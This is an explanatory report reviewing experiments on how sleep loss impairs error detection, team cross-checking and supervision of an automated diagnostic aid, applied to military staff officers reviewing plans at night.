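A failure at any step has the same visible result, a signed annex, but the causes differ. An officer with an outdated map needs new information to catch the error, while one who felt a doubt and let it go already had enough. Most experiments involve more than one of these steps, but each experiment is more relevant to some steps than to others.

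### A rule that reversed without warning

*Feedback Blunting* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at Washington State University that tested whether tired people notice when what they have learned no longer holds. The researchers kept 26 adults aged 22 to 40 in a laboratory for six days and nights. They randomly assigned 13 to stay awake for 62 hours and let the other 13 sleep. Everyone did the same decision task at the start, after the first group had missed two nights of sleep, and after two nights of recovery sleep.

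In the task, numbers appeared one at a time, and participants had less than a second to respond or hold back. They weren't told which numbers called for a response, so they had to learn this from the pretend money they won or lost. Then the experimenters reversed the rule without warning.

Ferguson reports in a university article, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, that rested people caught on to the rule change within 8 to 16 numbers. The sleep-deprived group still had "almost zero success" after 40. That could mean they were guessing, or still following the old rule and getting nearly everything wrong. In either case, they were not using their wins and losses to guide their choices.

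Whitney and colleagues considered two simpler explanations. The sleep-deprived group had more lapses of attention, as expected, but these could not account for the failure. The group also had not become significantly worse at searching a short list held in memory. However, the skin's electrical response to wins and losses, a sign of emotional reaction, was weaker in the sleep-deprived group, which the researchers called "feedback blunting." They suggest that a tired person may register an error but react too weakly to change course, or may fail to connect the bad result with the choice that caused it.

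The sleep-deprived group had also struggled to learn the original rule, so part of its later failure may reflect a general difficulty in learning from results rather than a specific one in giving up an old belief. The groups were small as well.

The participants' task was easier than a staff officer's because they learned of every mistake immediately, whereas an officer who accepts an impossible convoy plan doesn't find out until the trucks fail to arrive. But the participants also had under a second to decide about arbitrary numbers, which was harder than the officer's task. The officer can take a minute and already knows how fast trucks travel.

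The closest parallel is a change in a familiar routine. Suppose the convoy has used a paved road all week and the officer has approved a one-hour timing every night. On the officer's second night without sleep, the route moves to the mountains but the timing stays the same. In the interview *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision Making* (2015), Van Dongen, one of the four researchers, said that tired people can keep up well-practiced work with occasional errors. He expected the biggest problems when circumstances differ from the routine.

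### When people know that the rule has changed

In a later experiment, the same group told people about the change. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, tested 34 adults who had been awake for 31.5 hours and 15 who had slept. Participants saw pairs of letters, one letter at a time. At first, they clicked the left button when X followed A and the right button for any other pair. After 160 pairs, the experimenters announced that the target was now Y following B. The next 96 pairs mixed old letters with new ones.

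| Pair after the change | Correct button | Left clicks, sleep-deprived | Left clicks, rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then Y (new target) | Left | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| A, then X (old target) | Right | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| A, then Y | Right | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| B, then X | Right | 23.1% | 19.7% |

Most of the tired people's responses followed the new rule, but some still followed the old one. If left clicks on the new target count as hits and left clicks on the old target as false alarms, the group averages give a d' (sensitivity) of about 2.3 for the sleep-deprived group and 3.9 for the rested group, with a criterion, c, of about 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The tired people were therefore worse at telling the pairs apart but no more reluctant to respond, much like the helicopter pilots on their memory test.

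Whitney and colleagues write that performance "suffers dramatically" when a task requires flexibility, but their averages suggest that the change itself had a smaller effect. Before the announcement, the sleep-deprived group already clicked left for 16.6% of the pairs in which X followed B, compared with 2.3% in the rested group. The gap in d' between the groups was about 1.3 before the announcement and about 1.6 after it.

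The researchers also used genetic differences to examine whether inflexibility is just a result of lapses. Sleep-deprived people with two copies of one variant of a dopamine receptor gene adapted to the new rule about as well as when rested, but their vigilance still declined. This supports the view that inflexibility and lapses are separate problems, although dividing 34 people into three genetic groups leaves few in each.

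The difference between the two experiments suggests that a headquarters should tell its night staff plainly when the route changes, rather than expect them to infer it from the reports. But the announcement may not explain the difference, because the people in the 2015 experiment had also lost another night's sleep and had a different task.

### Keeping the picture up to date

An officer's ability to judge whether a claim is plausible depends on how well they understand the situation. Tired people can hold a short list in mind fairly well. MDedge, a medical news site, describes an experiment in which up to 51 hours without sleep left working memory essentially unaffected, although people took in new information less well. The helicopter pilots did get worse at a working-memory test, but they had to keep replacing the items they were holding in mind, which is more like following a battle through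 the night.

Tired people also lose track of where a fact came from. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* (Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson, 2023) describes an experiment in which people studied words spoken by a man or a woman. The sleep-deprived participants later recognized fewer of the words, and were less able to say which voice had spoken the ones they did recognize. Whitney and colleagues compare this to a mild, temporary amnesia and attribute it to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that ties an item to its context.

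Harrison and Horne found that sleep-deprived participants recognized recent events when prompted but could not recall when the events had happened. These participants were also more confident than rested people about ambiguous answers.

For a staff officer, this could mean comparing a claim with the wrong picture. Suppose one report at 2200 says that a bridge is open and another at 0100 says that it is down. At 0400 the officer may remember both reports without remembering which is newer, and may feel sure of the wrong one. The artillery teams in the hospital story and the crews who fired on their own platoon in 1991 may have failed at this same step. (Harrison and Horne mistakenly blame fighter pilots for that incident.)

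### Comparing the claim with the picture

People may still make the comparison itself quite well after a night without sleep. According to Harrison and Horne, people perform normally on intelligence tests and reading comprehension for up to two nights without sleep, and on well-practiced logical tasks for 36 hours or more. In one experiment, sleep-deprived doctors and medical students could still follow long, complex articles from a surgical journal.

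The usual explanation for why sleep loss impairs interesting work less than dull work is that people try harder when they are interested. Effort can also help with dull work, since researchers have restored tired people's performance on monotonous tests by paying them or telling them their scores. On this view, a tired officer who cares about a convoy should have no trouble working out that its timetable is impossible.

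In work described in Harrison and Horne's review, trained naval personnel played two simulated battle games after 30 to 60 hours without sleep (Wilkinson, 1964). In one game, they tracked and intercepted targets as well as ever. The other required them to plan ahead and weigh the pros and cons of each move, and they did substantially worse after 30 hours without sleep. Wilkinson thought this was because they found the second game less interesting, while Harrison and Horne point to the planning it required. The games differed in both respects, so the results fit either explanation.

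May and Kline (1987) tested military personnel over two nights without sleep. The participants coped well with problems they could solve by logical deduction, but became markedly worse at producing their own ideas.

Checking whether a claim is plausible requires both deduction and the ability to produce ideas. Once somebody asks whether a convoy can arrive on time, the answer follows by simple deduction. Thinking of the question is more like producing an idea, so a tired officer seems more likely to fail at that step.

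Experienced people also doubt many claims because several details together look wrong, even when they couldn't state a rule. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this skill, military cadets learned to sort items into categories by combining several features in a way that is hard to put into words. According to Scientist Live, the rested cadets' accuracy rose from 74% at the end of the first day to 78.3% at the start of the second, while the sleep-deprived cadets' accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.7%. Sleep helps people retain what they have just learned, so the difference may partly reflect weaker learning rather than poorer judgement. Weaker learning would matter less for an officer who has moved trucks for years and learned about them long before the sleepless night.

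### Registering the mismatch

Brain recordings offer some evidence on whether a tired person notices that something is wrong. People usually produce a small electrical signal over the front of the head, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of making a mistake. Researchers often measure it while people press a key to show which way a central arrow points, ignoring the arrows on either side.

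*Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a 2026 review, reports that sleep loss often weakens this signal. In some experiments the signal arrived at the normal time but was smaller. It also changed less over a session, often failing to adapt as errors accumulated the way it did in rested people.

Results for a later signal, which seems to reflect awareness of the mistake, are less consistent. In some experiments, it shrank after a night awake. In others, it was larger in the sleep-deprived people who performed worst. These people may have been upset by their errors but unable to correct them.

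Research on wins and losses also suggests that sleep loss dulls the response to bad results. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, 37 male students who stayed awake for 36 hours became worse at using negative feedback but could still use positive feedback. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which 56 adults had weaker responses to both wins and losses after one night awake. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* raises the possibility that several short nights in a row mainly spare the response to rewards.

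Researchers disagree about the cause. The experiment with 37 students suggests that poor vigilance may explain part of the difficulty with negative feedback, whereas Whitney and colleagues found that lapses could not explain their participants' difficulty. Rereading a line might help if the trouble comes from lapses, but a reader who sees the error and reacts too weakly could pass it again.

All these experiments measured how people reacted to their own mistakes or losses. A reader checking somebody else's annex has no mistake or loss of their own to react to, and has to find the error in the text.

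Memory experiments come closer to the task of noticing a wrong claim because people have to reject something false that someone else presents. In *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories*, people learned lists of related words and were later shown theme words that fitted the lists but had not been on them, such as "sleep" for a list with "bed," "dream" and "pillow." People who had stayed awake all night accepted 88% of these false words as having been on the lists, compared with 77% for people who had slept. In a further experiment, people who had stayed awake all night accepted 83% after a placebo and 74% after caffeine, which suggests that tiredness during the test contributed at least partly to the errors.

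The sleep-deprived group was worse than the group that had slept at rejecting new words that fitted the theme, but no worse at rejecting unrelated ones. It accepted 21% of the unrelated words, against 27% in the other group, so it was not simply saying yes to everything.

If the same holds for documents, a tired officer would probably still notice a water convoy routed across a lake. The one-hour timetable is more dangerous because, like every entry around it, it has a familiar place, a correct distance and an ordinary-looking time. But remembering a word is different from judging whether an event is possible, so the parallel is only suggestive.

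### Changing a plan that no longer works

Noticing a problem helps little if the officer doesn't act on it. Harrison and Horne studied this in a 1999 experiment with Masterplanner, a realistic business game for training managers. Players tried to sell a product and dominate its market. Each one-hour session began with a review of the results of their last decisions. As the game went on, the market filled up and strategies that had worked early stopped working.

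After 36 hours without sleep, the players kept returning to decisions that had succeeded before and put more effort into parts of the game that made little difference. They ended up insolvent or close to it, while rested players did well and could have continued. Yet the sleep-deprived players did as well as usual on a 30-minute test of critical reasoning about complex written material. They could evidently understand the facts but did not use them to change their plans.

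Bankruptcy may exaggerate how much the players' judgement had declined. Each session started from the results of the previous one, so a few slightly worse decisions could add up to bankruptcy. Harrison and Horne note that it is hard to choose a suitable score for games like this.

A card game gave Harrison and Horne a more direct measure. Players made 120 choices from four packs, trying to win as much as possible. Some packs offered large rewards but lost money overall, and others paid small rewards and made a profit. Rested players learned to avoid the losing packs, but sleep-deprived players kept choosing them despite heavy losses. They were still reluctant to switch when the experimenters adjusted the packs after 80 choices to make players rethink. The researchers doubt that the tired players had merely lost interest, because these players chose purposefully rather than at random.

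In both games, people were deciding whether to abandon their own plan. An officer reviewing another section's annex has less invested in it. That might make an error easier to act on, but it also gives the officer less reason to care about it.

An experiment by Kjellberg (1975) suggests that tired people give up more easily when they know a problem may have no solution. Two groups worked at their own pace on number patterns, and Kjellberg told only one group that a few were insoluble. After a night without sleep, that group spent less time on the task and attempted or completed fewer problems, even among the easy ones. The groups did not differ in this way when rested. A tired officer who expects no answer from the transport section before 0430 may likewise decide that a query is not worth the effort.

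### Giving way to somebody else's account

Tired people who question a claim seem easier to talk out of their doubts. Harrison and Horne describe experiments by Blagrove in which people recounted an event they had witnessed. Those short of sleep were less confident and more open to leading remarks. They were also more willing to change their accounts, particularly after criticism of their first version.

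This result and that of the reversal experiment, in which tired people failed to change their behavior after being told they were wrong, can both hold because the tasks differed. Blagrove's participants faced pressure from another person, whereas those in the reversal task had to work out a new rule from a series of wins and losses. Someone who is slow to learn from results can still give in quickly to a confident colleague. An officer who questions the convoy might therefore drop the matter when a planner replies that the database shows the same times.

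The experiment most like signing a document is in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016). According to Science's *Feeling sleepy?*, the researchers recruited 88 students from Michigan State University. They had the students do computer tasks and repeatedly warned them not to press the Escape key, because doing so would lose important data. In the final session, some students slept in the laboratory and others stayed awake all night. The next morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a summary of their activities in the laboratory, which falsely stated that the student had pressed the key.

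| | Sleep-deprived | Rested |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 50% | 18% |
| Signed by the end, after urging | 68% | 39% |

These figures come from UCI School of Social Ecology's *Sleep deprivation one reason people give false confessions*. Among students who refused at first, urging persuaded about a third of the sleep-deprived and about a quarter of the rested. Most of the difference between the groups therefore appeared at the first request.

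*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a review of research on testimony, describes sleep-deprived people as five times more likely to sign a false confession. Such a number can mislead if it compares odds. In the Michigan data, the odds of signing at the first request were about 4.6 times higher without sleep, but the share of students who signed was only 2.8 times higher.

Berkowitz, Frenda and colleagues, in *Feeling sleepy? You might be at risk of falsely confessing*, also gave the students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. To solve them, people have to doubt an answer that looks right, as the officer must with the convoy. They report that sleep-deprived students who answered impulsively were especially likely to sign. Students who felt very sleepy were also more likely to sign, whether or not they had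 slept.

The false statement resembles a staff product with an error in it, since it was a written summary containing a claim that the reader had grounds to reject. But a signature does not show whether a student missed the claim, came to believe it, or knew it was false and wanted to go home. No students received an accurate statement for comparison, so it is also unclear how much sleep loss made them worse at telling true from false and how much it made them more willing to sign anything.

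### Mixed results and coarse scores

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether sleep loss reduces cognitive flexibility. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies with 7 to 66 participants each. Eight found that flexibility declined, six found no significant change and two found an improvement. In the remaining study, flexibility declined in adolescents with obesity and improved slightly in those of healthy weight.

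The strongest counter-evidence comes from two French studies of hospital doctors, with 40 and 51 participants. The doctors took a card-sorting test in which they had to work out a rule from feedback, and the rule changed without warning. Those who had just worked a night shift did not do significantly worse than those who had spent the night at home, although they did worse on tests of processing speed and working memory. They had lost less sleep than the people in the 2015 reversal experiment, and they did not have to answer within a second. With more time, a tired person may be able to make up for a weak reaction to feedback. If so, this could also help in document review, which allows some time to think.

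Other results in the review are harder to interpret. It counts one study as showing no change, although the 12 sleep-deprived students got 75% of answers right on the Stroop test and the 11 rested students got 86%. The difference could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial loss. Another study found an improvement, but its 25 adults took the Stroop test after a normal night and again after 24 hours awake, so practice may have helped them the second time. A smaller follow-up to the reversal experiment, with 11 sleep-deprived people and 8 rested ones, again found a loss of flexibility, but it was the only study in the review that Sun and colleagues rated as low quality.

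Part of the inconsistency may come from how researchers score these tests. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) criticizes the reliance on overall scores, such as total errors or winnings. Two people can reach the same total in different ways, so a normal score may hide a change in how a tired person decides. The review recommends mathematical models that estimate the separate parts of a decision. It applied one to older data and found that sleep-deprived people responded less to differences in value and chose more erratically.

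*Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, a 2026 experiment with 40 people, used a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. After 40 hours awake, people gathered evidence more slowly on the hardest task. A slow build-up and a high threshold can both delay a response, but only a slow build-up means the person is getting less from the information.

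Coarse scores would cause the same problem in document review, because a count of missed errors does not show which of the four steps failed.

### The missing test

A direct test would give tired staff officers realistic documents containing claims that could not be true. None of these experiments did this, so the expectation that tired officers would miss such claims is an inference. The experiments with the reversed rule and the false confession used volunteers and students. The naval personnel, soldiers and cadets had military training, but they played games, solved problems and sorted items into categories rather than reviewing anyone's work.

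A fair version of the test would give rested and tired officers the same current map and plant only claims that match their sources. It would also need to include some true claims that look surprising. For example, a convoy might really arrive three hours early because it left early, and an officer who flagged that claim would show suspicion rather than good judgement.

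## Whether a second tired reader helps

Several people usually see a staff product before the commander does, so if one misses an error, such as an impossible convoy, another may find it. This helps less when each person misses more errors or when they miss the same ones, and sleep loss could make both more likely.

Researchers know far less about tired groups than about tired individuals. The US Navy said little research existed on how sleep loss affects people who analyze data and make decisions together (Stars and Stripes, *Navy studies how sleep deprivation affects group decision making*, 2018).

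### When teamwork protects tired people

*Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making* (Pasto, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) reports a Canadian study of 16 teams of four during 30 hours of sleep loss and continuous mental work. Three members of each team assessed threats in a military surveillance task and sent their judgements electronically to a leader, who made the final assessment. As the teams lost sleep, they became less accurate and took longer to decide, but their performance declined less than that of people who did the same task alone. Pasto and colleagues call this a "motivational gain," meaning that tired people seemed to try harder when they belonged to a team.

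Hoeksema-van Orden, Gaillard and Buunk (1998) found the opposite in an earlier experiment. Their sleepy teams showed social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than they would alone. Pasto and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the results to whether team members' tasks depended on one another. They draw on the collective effort model, which predicts that people work hard in a group when they expect their own effort to affect a result they care about.

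Document review may encourage loafing more than the Canadian task did, because a second reader can sign an annex without reading it and leave no sign of it. In the Canadian task, a team member who sent nothing would have left an obvious gap in the leader's information.

Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued* describes a study in which 171 British officer cadets solved mathematical problems, alone and in teams. Some took the test before military training, and others after drills, night watches and lack of sleep had exhausted them. Tired individuals did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams. In ISHN's *Teamwork can help overcome fatigue, study finds* (2011), the researcher Daniel Frings suggests that team members are more motivated and can compare solutions, which helps them avoid inflexible thinking.

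Mathematical problems suit this kind of comparison because someone with the right answer can usually show the others why it is right. An officer who spots the swapped digits in the water requirement can do the same. A doubt about the convoy is harder to settle, because the officer who raises it has only experience to set against the database. A second reader also often receives a document that looks finished, with no other solution to compare it with.

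### A night of simulated air battles

In *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance*, Barnes, Coovert and colleagues (2004) studied ten three-person teams of US Air Force officers who were waiting to train as air battle managers. After a week of instruction, each team worked from about 1800 on Friday until about 1100 on Saturday.

Every other hour, the team fought a 40-minute simulated battle. One member controlled reconnaissance drones and similar aircraft, another controlled fighters, and the third controlled bombers and jamming aircraft. The team's score was the value of enemy assets it destroyed minus the value of its own side's losses. Between battles, the officers took tests of reaction time, memory, arithmetic and multitasking.

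All eight battles had equivalent forces, distances and timing. The researchers disguised this by, for example, moving the action from Taiwan to Sri Lanka or replacing missile sites with ships, so that the teams could not predict events from memory.

Barnes and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that team performance fell by about 0.8 points for each additional unit of time awake. The coefficient they print is positive, which would normally mean that scores rose. The teams could have improved with practice, and no rested teams fought the same battles for comparison. The analysis also appears to count each team score three times, once for each member, so its 231 observations come from only 77 scores and the result looks more certain than it is. Nobody fought the battles alone, so the experiment cannot show whether teamwork made up for declines in individual performance.

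Of the individual tests, only arithmetic improved the prediction of team scores. The report gives the improvement in the model's fit as 6.28, but the two values it subtracts, 4,231.1 and 4,225.82, differ by 5.28. The corrected result would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Four authors and another official who signed the report missed the error, which shows that several names on a document don't guarantee that anyone has checked the numbers.

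While the study was still under way, Harville and colleagues predicted in a companion paper that tired team members would "tunnel in" on their own work, fail to notice when others were in trouble and stop sharing resources. A later Australian experiment measured something close to this.

### Less time for teammates

Greer, Matthews and colleagues kept 22 volunteers awake for 62 hours and had them repeatedly play a computer game developed for NASA. Team members earned points by dragging resources into a target zone and lost a point whenever a resource hit a barrier. The researchers reported the work in 2022 in *Impact of sleep deprivation on distributed team performance and cohesion* and published the full study in 2025 as *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Team Performance and Cohesion*.

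Each player could see four barriers that were invisible to the others. To reveal one to the whole team, a player had to pause for several seconds (Lutton, 2026, *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity*), so helping teammates reduced the player's own chance to score.

The researchers describe teams of four, but their statistics compare six teams and there were 22 volunteers, so some teams must have had fewer than four volunteers or included stand-ins. A team's performance was its members' total points. The 2022 analysis measured cohesion as the share of a player's responses used to reveal barriers.

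Both measures fell as the volunteers lost sleep. This suggests that tired players cut back on helping more than on scoring for themselves, since slowing down alone need not have changed the share of responses they spent on helping. According to Lutton, cooperation had noticeably declined after 21 hours awake, and productivity had dropped greatly by 36 hours. Someone who gets up at 0700 reaches 21 hours awake at 0400 on the first night.

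The teams differed greatly, and Greer and colleagues found that each adopted its own strategy. With only six teams, the average is a poor guide to what any particular staff would do. All the volunteers went without sleep, leaving no rested group for comparison, so boredom with the repeated game may also have contributed to the results. Lutton reports that the teams overestimated how well they were working together, but the figures given include a rating above the top of the ten-point scale, so they are unusable as evidence. The lead researcher's staff page, Adelaide University's *Mrs Ellyse Greer*, lists a 2026 follow-up whose title reports that night work also impairs team performance and cohesion.

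Checking a colleague's annex is similar to revealing a barrier, because it takes time from the officer's own work and mostly benefits somebody else. *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* reports that Americans donated less money after the change to daylight saving time, when people lose about an hour of sleep. Giving to charity is very different from checking a fuel table, but the result suggests that people can become less helpful long before they have missed a whole night's sleep.

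How a headquarters judges its officers could add to the problem. In an experiment on pay rather than sleep, Barnes (2011) found that teams rewarded partly for individual results worked faster but less accurately than teams rewarded only as a group. Their members also backed each other up less. A logistics officer who answers for the sustainment annex, but gets no credit for finding a mistake in the fires annex, faces a similar choice between doing their own work and checking a colleague's.

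### What two readers miss together

These experiments show how sleep loss affects a team's output, but not how often two tired people miss the same error. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that each of two readers misses a share *p* of the errors in a document. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is *p*². If the misses have a correlation *r*, then

- both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

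The correlation is 0 when the two readers' misses are unrelated and 1 when both readers miss exactly the same errors. The second term is the covariance of their misses, since each miss is a yes-or-no outcome with a variance of p(1 − p).

We can also interpret *r* as a rate of copying. Suppose the second reader copies the first reader's verdict on a share *r* of the lines and reads the rest independently. The pair then misses a share *p* of the errors on the copied lines and *p*² on the others. Weighting these shares by *r* and 1 − *r* and adding them gives the same formula.

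The values in this table are illustrative, because none of the team experiments measured *p* or *r* for people checking documents.

| Each reader misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 40% |

Suppose a rested reader misses 20% of errors and a tired one misses 40%. If the correlation between two tired readers' misses is 0.5, the pair misses 28% of errors, which is more than one rested reader. The pair does better than the rested reader only if the correlation is below about 0.17.

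If each reader misses a share p of the errors and their misses have a correlation of r, the second reader catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the errors that the first one missed. For two rested readers who each miss 20% of errors and whose misses are unrelated, this is 80%. For two tired readers who each miss 40% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, it is 30%, but the second signature on the document does not show which rate applies.

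Adding a second reader also increases the number of false alarms. Suppose two readers each wrongly flag 10 of the 95 good items in a list of 100. If their false alarms are unrelated and the staff investigates every item that either reader flags, it will investigate about 19 good items instead of 10. Investigating only the items that both readers flag would cut this to about one, but the staff would then ignore every real error that only one reader caught. With an order due at 0430, the staff may not have time to investigate 19 false alarms.

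### Why tired readers miss the same errors

Two readers' misses can be correlated even if the readers never speak to each other. Suppose they check half of their documents in the afternoon, when each misses 10% of the errors, and the other half at 0400 after a night awake, when each misses 70%. Each misses 40% on average. Working separately, they both miss 1% of the errors in the afternoon documents and 49% of those in the 0400 documents, which averages 25%. The formula gives 16% for unrelated misses, so working the same hours with the same sleep loss has produced a correlation of about 0.38.

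The arithmetic is the same if miss rates vary with the error instead of the hour. If each reader misses 10% of the easy half of the errors and 70% of the hard half, two readers working separately will again both miss 25% of all errors. The impossible convoy is probably one of the hard errors, so a combined catch rate based mostly on missing entries and swapped digits would overstate the pair's chance of catching it.

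A shared briefing can make an error hard to notice for everyone who heard it. If the briefing gave the convoy's old route on the paved road, neither officer has a reason to question the timing. Comparing the artillery teams' two charts could reveal a plotting mistake, but a wrong position in the original message would have appeared on both.

Lapses of attention should cause fewer shared misses, because two people reading a table separately are unlikely to lapse at the same line unless something about that part of the table makes both drift. A second tired reader should therefore help more with the missing escort on line 143 than with the convoy, provided both readers reach that line.

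That condition may not hold under a deadline. A rough estimate from the Canadian coding test is that an officer on a second night without sleep gets through 79 of the 180 deliveries in three hours. If two such officers both start at the top, they leave the same 101 lines unread. If one starts at the bottom, only the middle 22 lines go unread.

When two officers each check half of a document, nobody reads any line twice, so the result depends on both doing their share. Sleep loss may also make this kind of cooperation less reliable. Castillo and Dickinson (2022), in *Sleep restriction increases coordination failure*, found that short sleep made groups fail to coordinate more often when their results depended on whoever made the least effort. An officer who suspects that a colleague will skim the bottom half has less reason to check the top half carefully.

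When both officers read the whole document, each may read less carefully because the other has checked it or will. This can increase both the number of errors each officer misses and the overlap between them. If *p* rises from 20% to 30% as a result and *r* is 0.5, the pair misses 19.5% of errors, almost as many as the 20% missed by one reader who expects no help.

Readers can avoid some of this copying if each writes down doubtful lines before seeing the other's list. They can then compare lists, as the British cadets compared solutions. A written list should also help if the readers talk less as they tire. *The Behavioral Biology of Teams*, a review of research on crews in isolated and extreme settings, reports that in the few studies of communication in fatigued teams, most of them military, teams talked less or stopped talking, and performed worse.

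### A reader from another shift or place

A headquarters can avoid much of the shared tiredness by giving the document to somebody who has slept. If a tired officer misses 40% of errors, a fresh one misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, 8% of errors get past both. If the second officer is also tired and misses 40%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 28% get past both.

A fresh reader does not have to be especially good to help. Suppose the tired officer misses 40% of the errors, and an officer from another headquarters, who knows little about the operation, misses half. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 20%. A less capable reader can therefore be more useful than a better one who misses the same errors as the tired officer.

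The two readers' errors are unlikely to be completely independent, however. A fresh reader who checks the annex against the same faulty database will accept the same wrong figures. The reader also needs to know the current situation, and the quickest way to learn it is to ask the tired author, who may pass on the same mistaken belief about the road. Giving the reader the original reports and a current map would avoid this, but studying them takes longer than a five-minute briefing.

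Handing work from a tired person to a fresh one seems better than the reverse. *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks* describes an experiment with 183 people in which some gave instructions for building an abstract model and others followed them. Sleep-deprived people were slower and less accurate when following instructions, but performance improved when the person giving the instructions was sleep-deprived. A tired author may therefore still be able to explain an annex to a rested reader, but a tired reader may misunderstand it even if the author is rested. However, explaining how to build a model is simpler than describing a battle, and a tired author's clear explanation can still contain errors.

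Separate sleep schedules also reduce the time people spend working together. *The Behavioral Biology of Teams* describes a simulated Mars mission in which one of the six crew members napped habitually and had 20% fewer interactions with the others. Another crew member's body clock drifted out of step with the others'. As a result, the crew had less shared knowledge and fewer people available to monitor its systems and back each other up. A staff that splits its readers between shifts may lose some of the informal conversation in which people learn that a bridge is down or a route has changed.

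Another headquarters several time zones away could supply a reader who is awake at a better hour. When it is 0400 in Baghdad, it is 2000 or 2100 the previous evening in Washington, depending on the season. But that reader needs a secure connection and access to the same reports, and may raise more false alarms about things the local staff knows are normal.

Waking a day-shift officer at 0400 would be a poor substitute for a fresh reader, because that officer would start checking while still groggy and begin the next day short of sleep. A fresh reader has to be someone whose shift already includes that hour, so the headquarters has to keep that person off the previous day's work, even when it could use the help.

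## Tired operators checking an automated adviser (Berlin, 2011)

Because software does not tire, a headquarters without a rested reader at 0400 might let an automated aid do part of the work and have a tired officer check the result. Researchers have usually expected this to work poorly. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical software, warns that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

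In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey of the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment in which people did several tasks with a reliable automated aid. Some participants were rested, and others had been awake for more than 20 hours. The sleepy participants caught the aid's one mistake more often than the rested ones.

### One wrong diagnosis after 36 right ones

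The participants were 32 engineering students aged 19 to 32. They supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled its own oxygen, pressure and other conditions until something, such as a valve, broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause and send the right repair order. The warning light turned from red to green only if the order was correct. As side tasks, the students recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked a "communication link" icon that appeared about twice a minute.

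An automated aid offered a diagnosis with each alarm. Half the students then made the repair themselves. For the other half, the aid carried out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. Students in both groups could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), who describe the same simulation in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

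The students trained for four hours and passed a test on another day. Each then worked two sessions a week apart, one from 1000 to 1400 and the other from 0400 to 0800 after getting up at 0800 the previous morning. Half did the day session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three.

The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in the first session and 18 more in the second, then a wrong one at the end of its last block. In the night session, the wrong diagnosis came at about 0640 at the earliest, when the students had been awake for nearly 23 hours. Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis; 16 students saw it by day and 16 at night.

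### More checking at night

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the needed readings that students looked at | 92% | 97% |
| Average reaction time on the psychomotor vigilance test | 293 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds |
| Sleepiness rating, from 1 (alert) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |

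The extra three seconds are weak evidence of care on their own, because tired people take longer over most things. The drop in the share of readings that students skipped, from 8% to 3%, is better evidence.

Among the students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day, the nine who caught it had looked at every reading they needed for that fault. The seven who followed it had looked at 61.5% of those readings on average, and they had been checking less and less as the adviser kept giving correct diagnoses. At night, students kept checking at a high level throughout.

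This care took the students more effort, by their own account, and they rated the night session as more demanding. They also clicked the icon more slowly as the night went on, even while the aid was helping them. But their carbon dioxide records were no worse at night than by day.

Students whose aid carried out the repairs diagnosed faults as quickly at night as by day, but when they had to work without it in the last block, they were slower at night. Students whose aid only named the fault were no slower at night than by day in that block. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.05 for diagnosis time and weaker for control of the oxygen level). In the second session, the last block also came straight after the wrong diagnosis, which may have unsettled some students. Still, the result suggests that a headquarters that relies on an aid through the night could have trouble if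 the aid fails before morning.

### A result that depends on one student

Eight of the 32 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide those eight as unevenly as seven and one. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n, the probability that seven or more of the eight fall in the day group is

- [C(16, 7) × C(16, 1) + C(16, 8) × C(16, 0)] / C(32, 8) = 195,910 / 10,518,300 ≈ 0.019

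An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p is about 0.037. Reichenbach and colleagues reported a p below 0.02 from an analysis of variance, which suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no outcomes in small groups.

The result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level if one student had behaved differently. The p-value would have been 0.11 with two followers at night instead of one, or 0.08 with six by day instead of seven. The 95% confidence interval for the share of followers runs from about 20% to 70% by day and from less than 1% to 30% at night.

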